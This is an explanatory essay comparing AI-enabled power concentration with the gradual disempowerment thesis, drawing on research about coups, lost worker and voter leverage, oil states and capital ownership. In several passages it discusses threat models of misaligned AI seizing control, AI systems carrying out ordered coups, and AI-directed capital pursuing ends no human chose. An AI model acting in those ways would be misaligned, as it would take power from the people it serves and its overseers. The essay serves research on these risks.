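# How AI power concentration relates to the gradual disempowerment thesis

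## What each claim says and how the two differ

AI power concentration and gradual disempowerment are two accounts of how most people could lose influence over their societies because of advanced AI. In power concentration, a small group of humans comes to make the important decisions without effective checks from everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, humans as a whole lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in these areas, without any coordinated seizure of power.

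Both accounts consider a future in which AI can do most of the work people do now. Both start with people losing leverage, which is the influence they have because others need their work, taxes, military service, spending or consent. They differ on what happens to the elite, meaning the owners of the leading AI systems and the executives and officials who command them. The elite rule if power concentrates, but they lose control along with everyone else if gradual disempowerment runs its full course.

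### Power concentration

The usual starting point is *Extreme power concentration*, a long profile by Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought. Hadshar first published it in April 2025 with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems.

Hadshar's threshold for power concentration is a small number of people having the power to make all the important decisions about the future. Nothing today comes close. No country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and the revenue of Walmart, the largest company by revenue, equals about 0.6% of world GDP. Even a successful coup in a great power would fall short, because no single government makes all the important decisions, though it could be a large step toward that threshold. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would worry only about moderate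 concentration, within the range seen in history.

Other writers include permanence in the definition. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* describes a small group gaining "durable control" over everyone else's lives. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, require that AI enables an actor to acquire power, that the actor uses that power to disempower a majority, and that the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, so someone has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Hadshar offers some reasons: strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting, an AI-run government could preserve a dictator's values after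 the dictator dies, and a single global power would have no foreign rival to fear.

She describes three routes to this outcome: deliberate power grabs, economic forces, and the erosion of people's ability to understand events.

The power grab that gets the most attention is the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group deliberately and illegitimately seizes power using AI in place of human supporters. Seizing a state has normally required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. A group that controlled enough capable AI systems might no longer need them.

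Economic forces can also concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies has less to gain from looking after its citizens, a problem known as the intelligence curse. Wealth might also grow so unevenly that one company or country outproduces the rest of the world combined. Hadshar calls such routes speculative. To outgrow the rest of the world, she says, an actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

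Some of the damage to people's understanding of events would be deliberate. Companies and officials could hide what they are doing, or aim AI-driven lobbying at individual legislators. Other damage would be unintended. Change may come too fast to follow, and AI advisers may favour their makers' interests because no one checked how training had biased them. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the routes and doubts that it would be enough to concentrate power on its own. She worries most about the routes combining, because wealth buys political influence, political control helps its holders amass wealth, and a confused public can't stop either. She gives power grabs less weight relative to the other routes than her colleague Tom Davidson does, though both take all the routes seriously.

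In the interview, she describes how this might look in the United States. Elections continue and citizens still have the right to vote, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the technology companies that run them. Voters without jobs back whoever promises the best handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

### Gradual disempowerment

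Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues set out the other account in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed that July. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk dealt with deliberate misuse or with AI systems that suddenly turn against people. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity could lose its influence without either.

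They apply the word "alignment" to societies as well as to machines. An economy, a culture or a state is aligned, in their sense, to the degree that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with human preferences today, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things maintain that alignment: explicit human actions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the implicit effect of these systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
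3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI may follow those incentives more effectively than humans do, which would widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment spreads. Companies can turn economic power into influence over regulation, and favourable regulation into more economic power.
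6. If the systems drift together, humans will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. At the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive, which the authors count as an existential catastrophe.

The argument relies most on implicit control, the less familiar idea. Explicit control is easy to see, as when people vote, strike, boycott a company or donate to a cause. People exert implicit control without trying. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly looking after their own interests, maintain a vast system that delivers coffee to whoever wants it, and customers can pay because they also do work that somebody needs. Governments depend on people in the same way. Even a totalitarian ruler needs humans to staff the security forces, and they can question or refuse orders.

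Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep states responsive. They add that its importance is hard to recognise because no one has ever seen a society without it. People might therefore overlook the danger, and the evidence has to come from partial cases, such as states that live on oil revenue.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that using one system to keep another in check, an obvious reply to its fifth claim, only shifts the burden. For example, if automation destroys wages, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then lose their economic power over the state, and depending on it for income would give it power over them.

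"Gradual Disempowerment" also distinguishes two degrees of loss. The first is relative disempowerment, in which people may live well, perhaps better than now, while their share of influence shrinks. They might receive income from investments or the state even as most economic activity came to serve AI operations. The paper's cultural example is Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists in some ways produce and share more elaborate work than ever, though their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In politics, citizens would still vote, but the politicians they elected would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

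In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. People might be unable to understand laws without a machine to interpret them, and governments might treat human involvement as a security risk. Milder disempowerment could be hard for the people living under it to notice, because growth, crime rates and public services might all look excellent.

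All of this can happen without anyone planning it. Companies resist regulation to protect future profits, states compete for strategic advantage, and those who hold back lose ground to rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economic debate often focuses on AI concentrating power among a small group of humans. They say one must also consider a handover, in which people give decisions to AI systems until humans no longer direct the outcome. They argue that AI labour may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for humans to oversee, which would be a problem for owners as well as workers. They do not deny that power could concentrate on the way to a handover. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts their mechanism as a route to concentration but finds little argument that it would disempower all humans.

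### Who holds power, and whether anyone sought it

Hadshar proposed a way to sort these outcomes in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes from September 2025. The notes grew partly out of exchanges with Nora Ammann, one of the six authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Hadshar draws a two-by-two grid. One axis runs between humans and AI systems as the holders of concentrated power. The other asks whether someone sought that power or whether it emerged from the behaviour of many actors, none of whom planned the result. With an example in each corner, the grid looks roughly like this:

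| | Humans end up with power | AI systems end up with power |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sought it | A small group stages an AI-enabled coup | Misaligned AI systems seize control |
| It emerged | Automation enriches a few owners until governments answer to them | Institutions hand over decisions bit by bit |

She treats both axes as spectra and expects most real scenarios to contain some of everything. She does not think any corner is obviously the least bad. She is not convinced that rule by a few humans is clearly better than rule by AI, and she asks those who disagree to make their case.

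The grid leaves out speed, although one of the two accounts has "gradual" in its name. Hadshar thinks it matters more whether some actor is consciously trying to concentrate power, because speed is a poor guide to intention. A deliberate power grab can unfold over many years of democratic backsliding. On the other hand, companies under competitive pressure might deploy extremely persuasive AI before anyone has built defences against it, and within months most people could lose the ability to act in their own interests without anyone having intended it.

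One reader objected that every system that survives has to seek power, so the "emergent" cases just involve slower power-seekers, and suggested distinguishing the cases by speed instead. Hadshar conceded that "emergent dynamics" is vague and that deliberate power grabs tend to be quicker, but she kept the distinction between them. It matters for remedies because investigators can expose a conspiracy and courts can punish it, whereas removing any one participant changes very little when people lose power through everyone's ordinary incentives.

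She also notes that the grid leaves out a possibility. When AI systems displace humans, power could stay spread among many actors, none of them human. She calls this a power shift, as opposed to a concentration of power, and has no firm view on which is more likely. An economy of countless AI-run firms trading mostly with one another would be a power shift. People in it could be as powerless as under a single AI ruler, even though there would be no monopoly for a competition regulator to break up.

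Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes sharply between human and AI control. He calls humanity disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. Even one dictator's whims count as human influence, so humanity would not be disenfranchised in a world where a single human ruled billions, although almost no one in it would have a say. He separates disenfranchisement from incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build decent day-to-day lives. He uses "relative disempowerment" to mean roughly disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and "absolute disempowerment" to mean both together.

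### Three test cases

Suppose an elected leader spends ten years dismantling the checks on the office, one court and one agency at a time. Although slow, this is power concentration rather than gradual disempowerment, because a human seeks the power and gets it. Hadshar places a very similar example, a cabal of politicians with a ten-year plan, near the power-seeking end of her axis. It is less clear whether to call it a coup, and in a note to her 80,000 Hours profile she describes the line between backsliding and an "executive coup" as blurry and political. If the leader used AI to replace officials who would have refused to cooperate, the term "AI-enabled coup" would fit.

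Suppose the owners of a few AI companies grow immensely rich through automation and want nothing from politics. Other people's wages shrink, a rising share of tax revenue comes from these companies, and ministers start to consult the owners before each budget. Just by running their businesses, the owners also decide which AI systems get built, how they are deployed and who benefits. Hadshar expects these decisions to become some of the most important there are. Elections continue, but their results matter less and less.

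Each step in this story follows from ordinary incentives and the declining need for other people's work, without anyone seizing power. This is the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the result is power concentration, because a small group of humans makes the important decisions without effective checks. It falls short of full gradual disempowerment only because the owners still have their influence.

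Gradual disempowerment is largely a claim about a process, while power concentration is largely a claim about where power ends up, so the same events can support much of both. Hadshar notes that the dynamics that could disempower all humans could also disempower most of them and leave the remaining few with extreme power. In a separate profile, 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, the process begins with human winners, as the first firms and politicians to adopt AI benefit from it and their success pushes competitors to follow. The two claims conflict over what happens to the winners later.

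Finally, a company's human board might approve whatever its AI systems propose. The directors formally hold all the power, but whether they have control depends on what would happen if they said no. If they approve proposals because they are good, and could reject one without serious harm to the company, they have delegated work and kept control. But if they cannot follow the reasoning, or if a refusal would ruin the company, they have handed over their decisions even though they still formally approve them. The 80,000 Hours profile on gradual disempowerment describes a scenario in which boards go against the advice of their AI systems and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The AI in that example is doing what the company wanted from it rather than disobeying.

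A board that delegates decisions to AI and a board that has surrendered control to it look much the same from outside. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, but both boards could score the same on that measure. It would be more useful to know how often directors overrule the AI and what they lose when they do. The directors who have surrendered control might even be the apolitical owners some years later, still holding their shares, their seats and the legal right to decide.

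## The shared cause: people lose leverage when their work is not needed

The accounts of AI power concentration and gradual disempowerment both begin when employers, governments and armies no longer need most people. They differ on whether power ends up with a few humans or with none.

### Economic leverage

Workers can influence an economy by stopping work and by spending their wages, which gives businesses a reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues give rough US figures for both. Pay for work accounts for about 60% of GDP, a share they describe as remarkably stable for over a century, though other estimates put it nearer 55% today. Consumer spending accounts for about 70%, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data they retrieved in December 2024. The two percentages overlap because the first is a share of income and the second is a share of spending. Worldwide,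 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour.

If AI takes over the work, people lose leverage both as workers and as consumers. A strike no longer stops production, and households have less to spend unless investments or the state replace the lost wages. Businesses would then cater to whoever has the money.

Earlier machines also took people's jobs, but they took over narrow tasks and left others for people to move into. A calculator does arithmetic, while a person still decides what to calculate and what the answer means. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that AI could compete at nearly all cognitive work, which would leave displaced workers with no other work to move into. Even the earlier transitions could hurt workers for decades. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic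 Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites Britain from 1790 to 1830, when wages stagnated although output per worker rose rapidly. Hand-weavers facing the power loom had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

Wages might not fall steadily. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) mention another version in which automation stalls partway and wages drop sharply but later recover. If a few tasks that only humans can do delay everything else, the people who do them could become more valuable for a time. A few years of rising pay would therefore be weak evidence of where wages will end up.

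Workers could lose bargaining power well before they lose their jobs. Drago and Laine expect large office-based firms to begin by hiring fewer juniors, since that attracts less anger than layoffs. Layoffs would follow, starting with the most junior staff, perhaps when a recession gave managers a reason. Meanwhile, employers and students would stop paying for training in skills they expected AI to acquire, which would make people easier to replace.

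Large organisations also need their staff's consent. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. As 80,000 Hours observes, anyone running something that large has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove the need to persuade them.

### Political leverage

Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance helped make states more inclusive. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

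Military technology has changed this bargain before. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power became less concentrated, and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could concentrate power again, because whoever commanded them would need few soldiers.

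Taxes are the easiest part of the bargain to quantify. Irwin, Wu and Barez reproduce a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If, for example, ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP. It falls to 18% when the labour share is 20%, and to about 5% when the labour share is 5%.

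A government in that position would have to tax something else, such as the profits of AI companies, and would then depend less on its workers. Drago and Laine suggest watching national budgets for this change. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would see it as a sign of trouble if AI's share of revenue moved towards these levels.

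Officials also check rulers' power by interpreting rules, questioning instructions and sometimes refusing to carry them out. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if rulers can control them, don't take bribes, build rival centres of power or object on grounds of conscience. Citizens might welcome a civil service that doesn't take bribes, but it would also never refuse a ruler's orders.

Soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their communities risks losing the army's loyalty. This check has often failed. 80,000 Hours cites Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out a coup in 1981. Such small groups succeed when everyone else stands aside. AI would leave fewer people in a position to intervene, and AI surveillance could help a state break up protests before they grow.

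People could still vote if their work were no longer needed. But a government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. If AI removed those risks, elections would depend much more on whether those in power were willing to respect the result.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply the intelligence curse to companies as well as governments. They think both look after ordinary people now because people generate taxes and profits and can threaten the position of those in charge. A government has a reason to build schools that train engineers because it will tax the engineers' salaries. Technology companies have offered free meals and laundry to employees whose skills they badly needed.

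One objection is that some jobs will survive because customers want a human. Parents, for example, may insist on human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that the demand for teachers would remain but the state would have no incentive to fund the schools. Their reply assumes that economic return decides what governments fund. Democracies already spend heavily on retired people, who vote but mostly no longer work. But retired people live among workers who still have leverage and expect to retire one day themselves. No democracy has had to support a population in which almost nobody's work was needed.

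Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop the rest of the economy. Oil states also still need people to run the industry, the government and the army. AI keeps improving and could eventually do all of that work.

Drago and Laine's argument starts from the incentives of powerful organisations, whereas Kulveit and colleagues start from the systems that make up a society. Both arguments end with a population that nobody has a material reason to serve. The intelligence curse explains why most people would lose influence, but Drago and Laine leave open whether the elite would keep theirs. They expect humans to control the powerful organisations "at least for a while". One of their bad endings is a permanent aristocracy descended from today's AI investors, which would be power concentration. Another is human extinction,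 as the economy slowly comes to favour AI power over human prosperity.

### The evidence from oil states

The closest evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a source such as oil rather than taxes. If governments serve people because they need their taxes, these states should be less accountable than others. Ross (2014) reviewed the research in *What have we learned about the resource curse?* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

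The best-known challenge was Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). It argued that earlier studies, which compared countries over fairly short periods, could confuse cause and effect. A badly governed country might stay a dictatorship and also depend on oil because few other industries can grow there. To avoid this problem, Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800.

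Haber and Menaldo examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In eight, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also ran regressions on 163 countries, controlling for each country's fixed characteristics and for events that affected all countries in a given year. In these regressions, more oil income went with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

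Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. One was that the study of 53 countries had no control group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic over time, but countries without oil became much more so. The other objection was that oil's effect had changed. Until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross compared how often countries became democracies before and after this change:

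| Chance of a transition to democracy in a given year | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil income up to $100 per person | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Oil income above $100 per person | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Oil income up to $500 per person | 1.66% | 3.51% |
| Oil income above $500 per person | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to how often countries became democracies. Afterwards, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers and nearly five times the rate of major producers. Andersen and Ross also reran the 163-country regressions, allowing oil's effect on democracy to change partway through the period. The later effect was negative, and it was statistically significant for any change year from 1982 to 1990.

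The reply makes a convincing case that a curse exists, but the estimated effect is modest. Over five years, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by about one point if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross believe that oil money helped autocrats survive the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, though they say they can't prove it. Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reports that most published studies are consistent with a curse but that scholars disagree considerably about how it works.

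That disagreement matters for AI. Oil may protect rulers because it lets them leave people untaxed, which is the mechanism the AI argument relies on. But it may also protect them because it lets them buy support, in which case they still depend on the people whose support they buy.

The change in the 1970s also suggests that it matters who collects the money. AI companies, like the old oil companies, may keep much of the profit, and Irwin, Wu and Barez point out that multinationals can shift profits to low-tax countries. A state that failed to tax these companies would be short of money while they were very rich. Its citizens might still lose influence, but the oil research doesn't test whether that would happen in this way.

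Andersen and Ross note that, in other studies, oil income keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. The evidence therefore does not show that a windfall destroys democracies.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had long-serving autocrats and, from 1995 to 2014, resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty. Irwin, Wu and Barez are therefore wrong to include Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Omanis had little say but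 much better lives, which resembles relative disempowerment, while Equatorial Guinea was closer to absolute disempowerment.

Eibl and Hertog explain generous welfare in such states mainly by the threat of revolt. This supports the idea that leverage matters, because rulers who didn't need people's taxes still had to fear their anger. Drago and Laine doubt this threat would work against a government with advanced AI, because it could spot nearly all serious opposition and might defend itself with cheap drones.

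### Would Norway's institutions survive automation?

Norway is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a windfall must corrupt a state. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and the country ranks near the top of the world for human development. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, attributes this to conditions that other countries can't easily copy. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

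However, oil took little leverage away from Norwegians, because about 70% of state revenue still comes from other sources and Norwegians still staff the ministries, courts, newspapers and armed forces. Norway shows that good institutions can handle a large new source of income while people keep their jobs. Automation could also take those jobs, including those of the officials and journalists who make the institutions work.

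Norway offers some encouragement because its people could already hold their government to account when the oil money arrived. Voters elsewhere could likewise decide, while governments still need them, who may own and command powerful AI. 80,000 Hours counts voters, civil society and the media among the groups that hold power today and will fight to keep it, if they can tell what is going on. But AI may change an economy faster than elections can respond, so Norway's example supports acting early more than it supports trusting good institutions to cope later.

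### What the shared cause means for remedies

Because both dangers come from lost leverage, some measures should help against both, most clearly transparency. 80,000 Hours recommends making AI developers and governments disclose what their systems can do, how they use them and what rules they train them to follow, with better protection for whistleblowers. Kulveit and colleagues want to track AI's share of GDP, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and their role in courts, policymaking and security forces. A public register of the AI systems that each ministry uses, and for which decisions, could reveal that one company advises the whole government or that officials have stopped making decisions themselves. But people can act on such information only while they still have some leverage.

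AI advisers that represent ordinary people could help too. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests and keep up with competitors no human could match. Drago and Laine also want AI that answers directly to its individual user. Such a delegate could read a thousand-page bill for a voter or bargain for a group of tenants. But it might favour its maker, and a user who couldn't follow its reasoning would have no more control over it than a company board has over AI systems whose proposals it can't follow.

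Taxing AI does less to restore leverage. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text that companies use to measure language model use. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe the government ten cents for each dollar of use it bills. Countries would collect the tax where people use the AI, so even those without data centres would benefit. But the tax would exempt AI that businesses use to make other products, so it would do little to discourage employers from replacing workers. It could also make the government dependent on AI revenue, like the rentier states that Irwin, Wu and Barez warn about.

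Other remedies reduce one danger and increase the other. The sharpest conflict is over how many AI developers there should be. A single project would have no rivals, so it could move carefully and keep humans in charge of decisions. But it would also put the world's most powerful technology under one management. Drago and Laine reject this option because nobody could correct the people in control if they turned out to be corrupt. They prefer to spread AI widely and strengthen defences against its misuse, which would weaken the security case for centralising it. However, many competing developers would each have a reason to cut corners and give their systems more freedom.

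A monopoly might not do much to prevent a handover, though. Kulveit and colleagues worry about competition among the companies and states that use AI as well as those that build it. Two banks that bought the same system from the same developer would still compete, and the one that let it act without waiting for human approval might win. To stop that, the developer would have to control how every customer used its product, which would concentrate power even further. Having several developers wouldn't guarantee that power was widely shared either, since five companies with hardly any human employees could leave it with a few dozen people.

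Limits that bind all competitors would avoid some of this trade-off. Governments could require human approval for critical decisions or restrict what AI systems may own, without merging the developers. Kulveit and colleagues see such rules mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and countries that adopt it alone may fall behind those that don't.

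An AI system that does exactly what its commander says is less likely to take control for itself, but it would also carry out a coup if ordered to. 80,000 Hours favours training AI systems to follow the law, so that they would refuse illegal orders as a conscientious officer might. This would restore a check that automation removes. But in a crisis, an AI system would then decide which human orders were lawful.

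## Would the owners of AI keep their wealth and influence?

If nobody needs people's work, most people lose their income and economic leverage. People who live off capital keep their income, at least at first. Tom Davidson's economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is based on this difference.

Davidson accepts that human wages will disappear. But a small fraction of humans will still own the assets that produce income without human workers. These owners wouldn't have to understand the new economy to profit from it, because superhuman AI could invest for them.

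AI systems might also earn money. If they don't, all income comes from capital and goes to humans. If they do, competition may push their wages down to subsistence, since companies can quickly build more computers to run more AI workers. If AI wages stay high anyway, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson concludes that economic power would become highly concentrated, but that humans would still hold it.

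He also doubts that competition would force owners to give their property to AI. Owners might fall behind if they insisted on approving every trade, but they could let AI systems trade unsupervised and still keep the profits.

### How concentrated ownership could become

The effect of vanishing wages on a group depends on how much capital it owns. Its share of national income is

s·l + (1 − s)·k

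where s is the labour share, l is the group's share of all wages, and k is its share of all capital income. As an illustration, with made-up numbers, suppose the poorer half of a country earns 25% of wages and 2.5% of capital income. With a labour share of 60%, it receives 16% of national income. If the labour share falls to zero, it receives 2.5%. All the income still goes to humans, but 97.5% of it goes to the richer half. The poorer half could still end up better off than before if the economy grew more than 6.4-fold.

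*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that inequality would keep growing after that. Today, the inequality created when the rich save partly corrects itself, because extra capital earns lower returns and makes workers more valuable. For example, a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. This correction would end if robots could swing the hammers themselves.

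Many people would enter such an economy with almost no wealth. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and that 42% owned no stock in 2022. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and cheap houses contribute nothing to building robots or running data centres.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from an essay on the blog No Set Gauge that if everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return, and today's differences in wealth become permanent. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, because the rich save more and can make investments that are closed to others. Private firms, whose shares ordinary savers can seldom buy, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

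Jan Kulveit and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised this barrier as an objection when they replied to Davidson's notes. Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Davidson answered that such barriers favour the humans who are allowed in. An AI system would face them too, probably in a stricter form. Duvenaud suggested that AI systems inside the most successful companies could copy themselves and exploit their position, but he didn't explain why they would outgrow human investors with the same access and their own AI help. Davidson has the better argument on this point, because the barriers are a good reason to expect concentration but not to expect that every human will lose out.

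### Property, taxes and dependence on the state

Kulveit also replied that owning something requires a state to enforce the owner's rights. Davidson objected that this is already true. Duvenaud answered that people who lose their savings now can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. In a fully automated economy, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds would deepen people's dependence on the state because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the state gains power over the people it pays.

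In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud described how this could damage politics. When people create their own wealth, one person's success needn't hurt anyone else, but if everyone lives on a fixed pot of public money, each group gains by arguing that another deserves less, and the government has to judge whose way of life to fund. Duvenaud also expects unemployed people to have far more time to protest. A state that could tolerate road blockades when most people had jobs might restrict civil liberties if 30% or 40% of the population were free to join in. He conceded that people could also campaign together for a larger pot, so one group's gain wouldn't have to be another's loss.

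Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people once got from their jobs and now get by going to the gym. A society could likewise find deliberate ways to share power once people no longer got it from their work. People would have to set up these arrangements before they lost the power to insist on them.

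But capital can move abroad to escape taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax rate. If the investor puts all new money into the other country and earns 5% a year, they will have twice as much there as in the first country after around a decade. At a 100% return, this takes no more than a year. The country that attracted the most capital might then outgrow the rest of the world combined and become too powerful to sanction. Trammell and Patel therefore think a lasting tax would need international coordination, which they expect to become harder.

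This gives owners some protection that people living on public payments lack. A government that depends on AI profits has to worry about driving the owners away. It could still seize their property, and might do so if its own AI systems could run the companies. But seizure would transfer the wealth to whoever controlled the state. If humans controlled it, power would pass from one part of the elite to another.

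### The landed aristocracy

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) uses the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution as an example of a wealthy elite that lost its position. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, which was then the main form of capital. They were well placed to make the huge investments that the new industries needed. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or irrelevant, in some countries without violence.

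Millidge gives several reasons. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital with much higher returns than farmland, and most of the growth went to newcomers. Landowners couldn't buy a share of everything, because nobody could identify all the firms that would matter. They also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site, since only the industrialists knew how much a factory there would earn. A farm's yield was easier to predict, so landlords had been able to take nearly all of a tenant's surplus as rent.

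Owners also know less about a business than its managers do. Millidge expects this problem to get much worse when AI systems run companies faster than investors can follow. Humans might then lose practical control long before they lose legal ownership. Kulveit made a similar point to Davidson, that a person may have no say over income collected in their name. Britain's tax office, for example, collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say over the money.

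Readers disputed the example in the LessWrong comments on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. One noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families whose titles survived, and that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. Both could be right, because a family can stay rich while its share of national wealth falls. Duvenaud, who uses the English aristocracy as his example, believes it became slightly poorer even in absolute terms, but he gave no figures.

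A more serious difficulty is that the industrialists were independent people who kept the fortunes they made, whereas an AI entrepreneur might be someone's property. Trammell and Patel expect new fortunes to stop displacing old ones because the entrepreneurs would themselves be capital, which owners could pass on to their children. One LessWrong commenter argued that the aristocrats would have kept their share if a matching share of the industrialists had worked only to enrich them. So the example applies to human owners of AI only if AI systems keep some of what they earn or use it for purposes their owners didn't choose.

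Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that pursue their own goals, because agents that follow human wishes would be more useful. He thinks independent agents could still result from mistakes, hostile humans, or companies gradually giving their systems more autonomy.

### How fast AI-directed capital would have to grow

Suppose that AI systems do control some capital. Here "AI-directed" means capital that they use for ends no human chose, whoever legally owns it. Capital that an AI manages faithfully for its owner still counts as human-directed. As an illustration, let AI-directed capital start at 1% of the total and grow faster than the rest by a constant rate g. It reaches half after ln(99)/g years:

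| How much faster AI-directed capital grows | Its share after 25 years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1% | Never |
| 1 point a year | 1.3% | About 460 years |
| 5 points a year | 3.4% | About 92 years |
| 20 points a year | 60% | About 23 years |

AI-directed capital would displace human owners only if it grew faster than their capital for a long time. Fast growth alone wouldn't be enough, because the owners' capital could grow just as fast. The dispute is over whether anything would make AI-directed capital grow faster.

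Human owners could fall behind AI systems because humans spend money on themselves. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy the people who save the most eventually own almost everything, and the same reasoning would apply to AI systems that reinvested all their earnings. But spending would threaten small owners long before the richest, who spend a smaller share of their capital. If a household spent 5% of its capital each year, its wealth would grow about 5 percentage points a year slower than that of an AI system that spent nothing. For a billionaire who spent $5 million a year, the gap would be half a point, and AI-directed capital with that advantage would take about 920 years to catch up.

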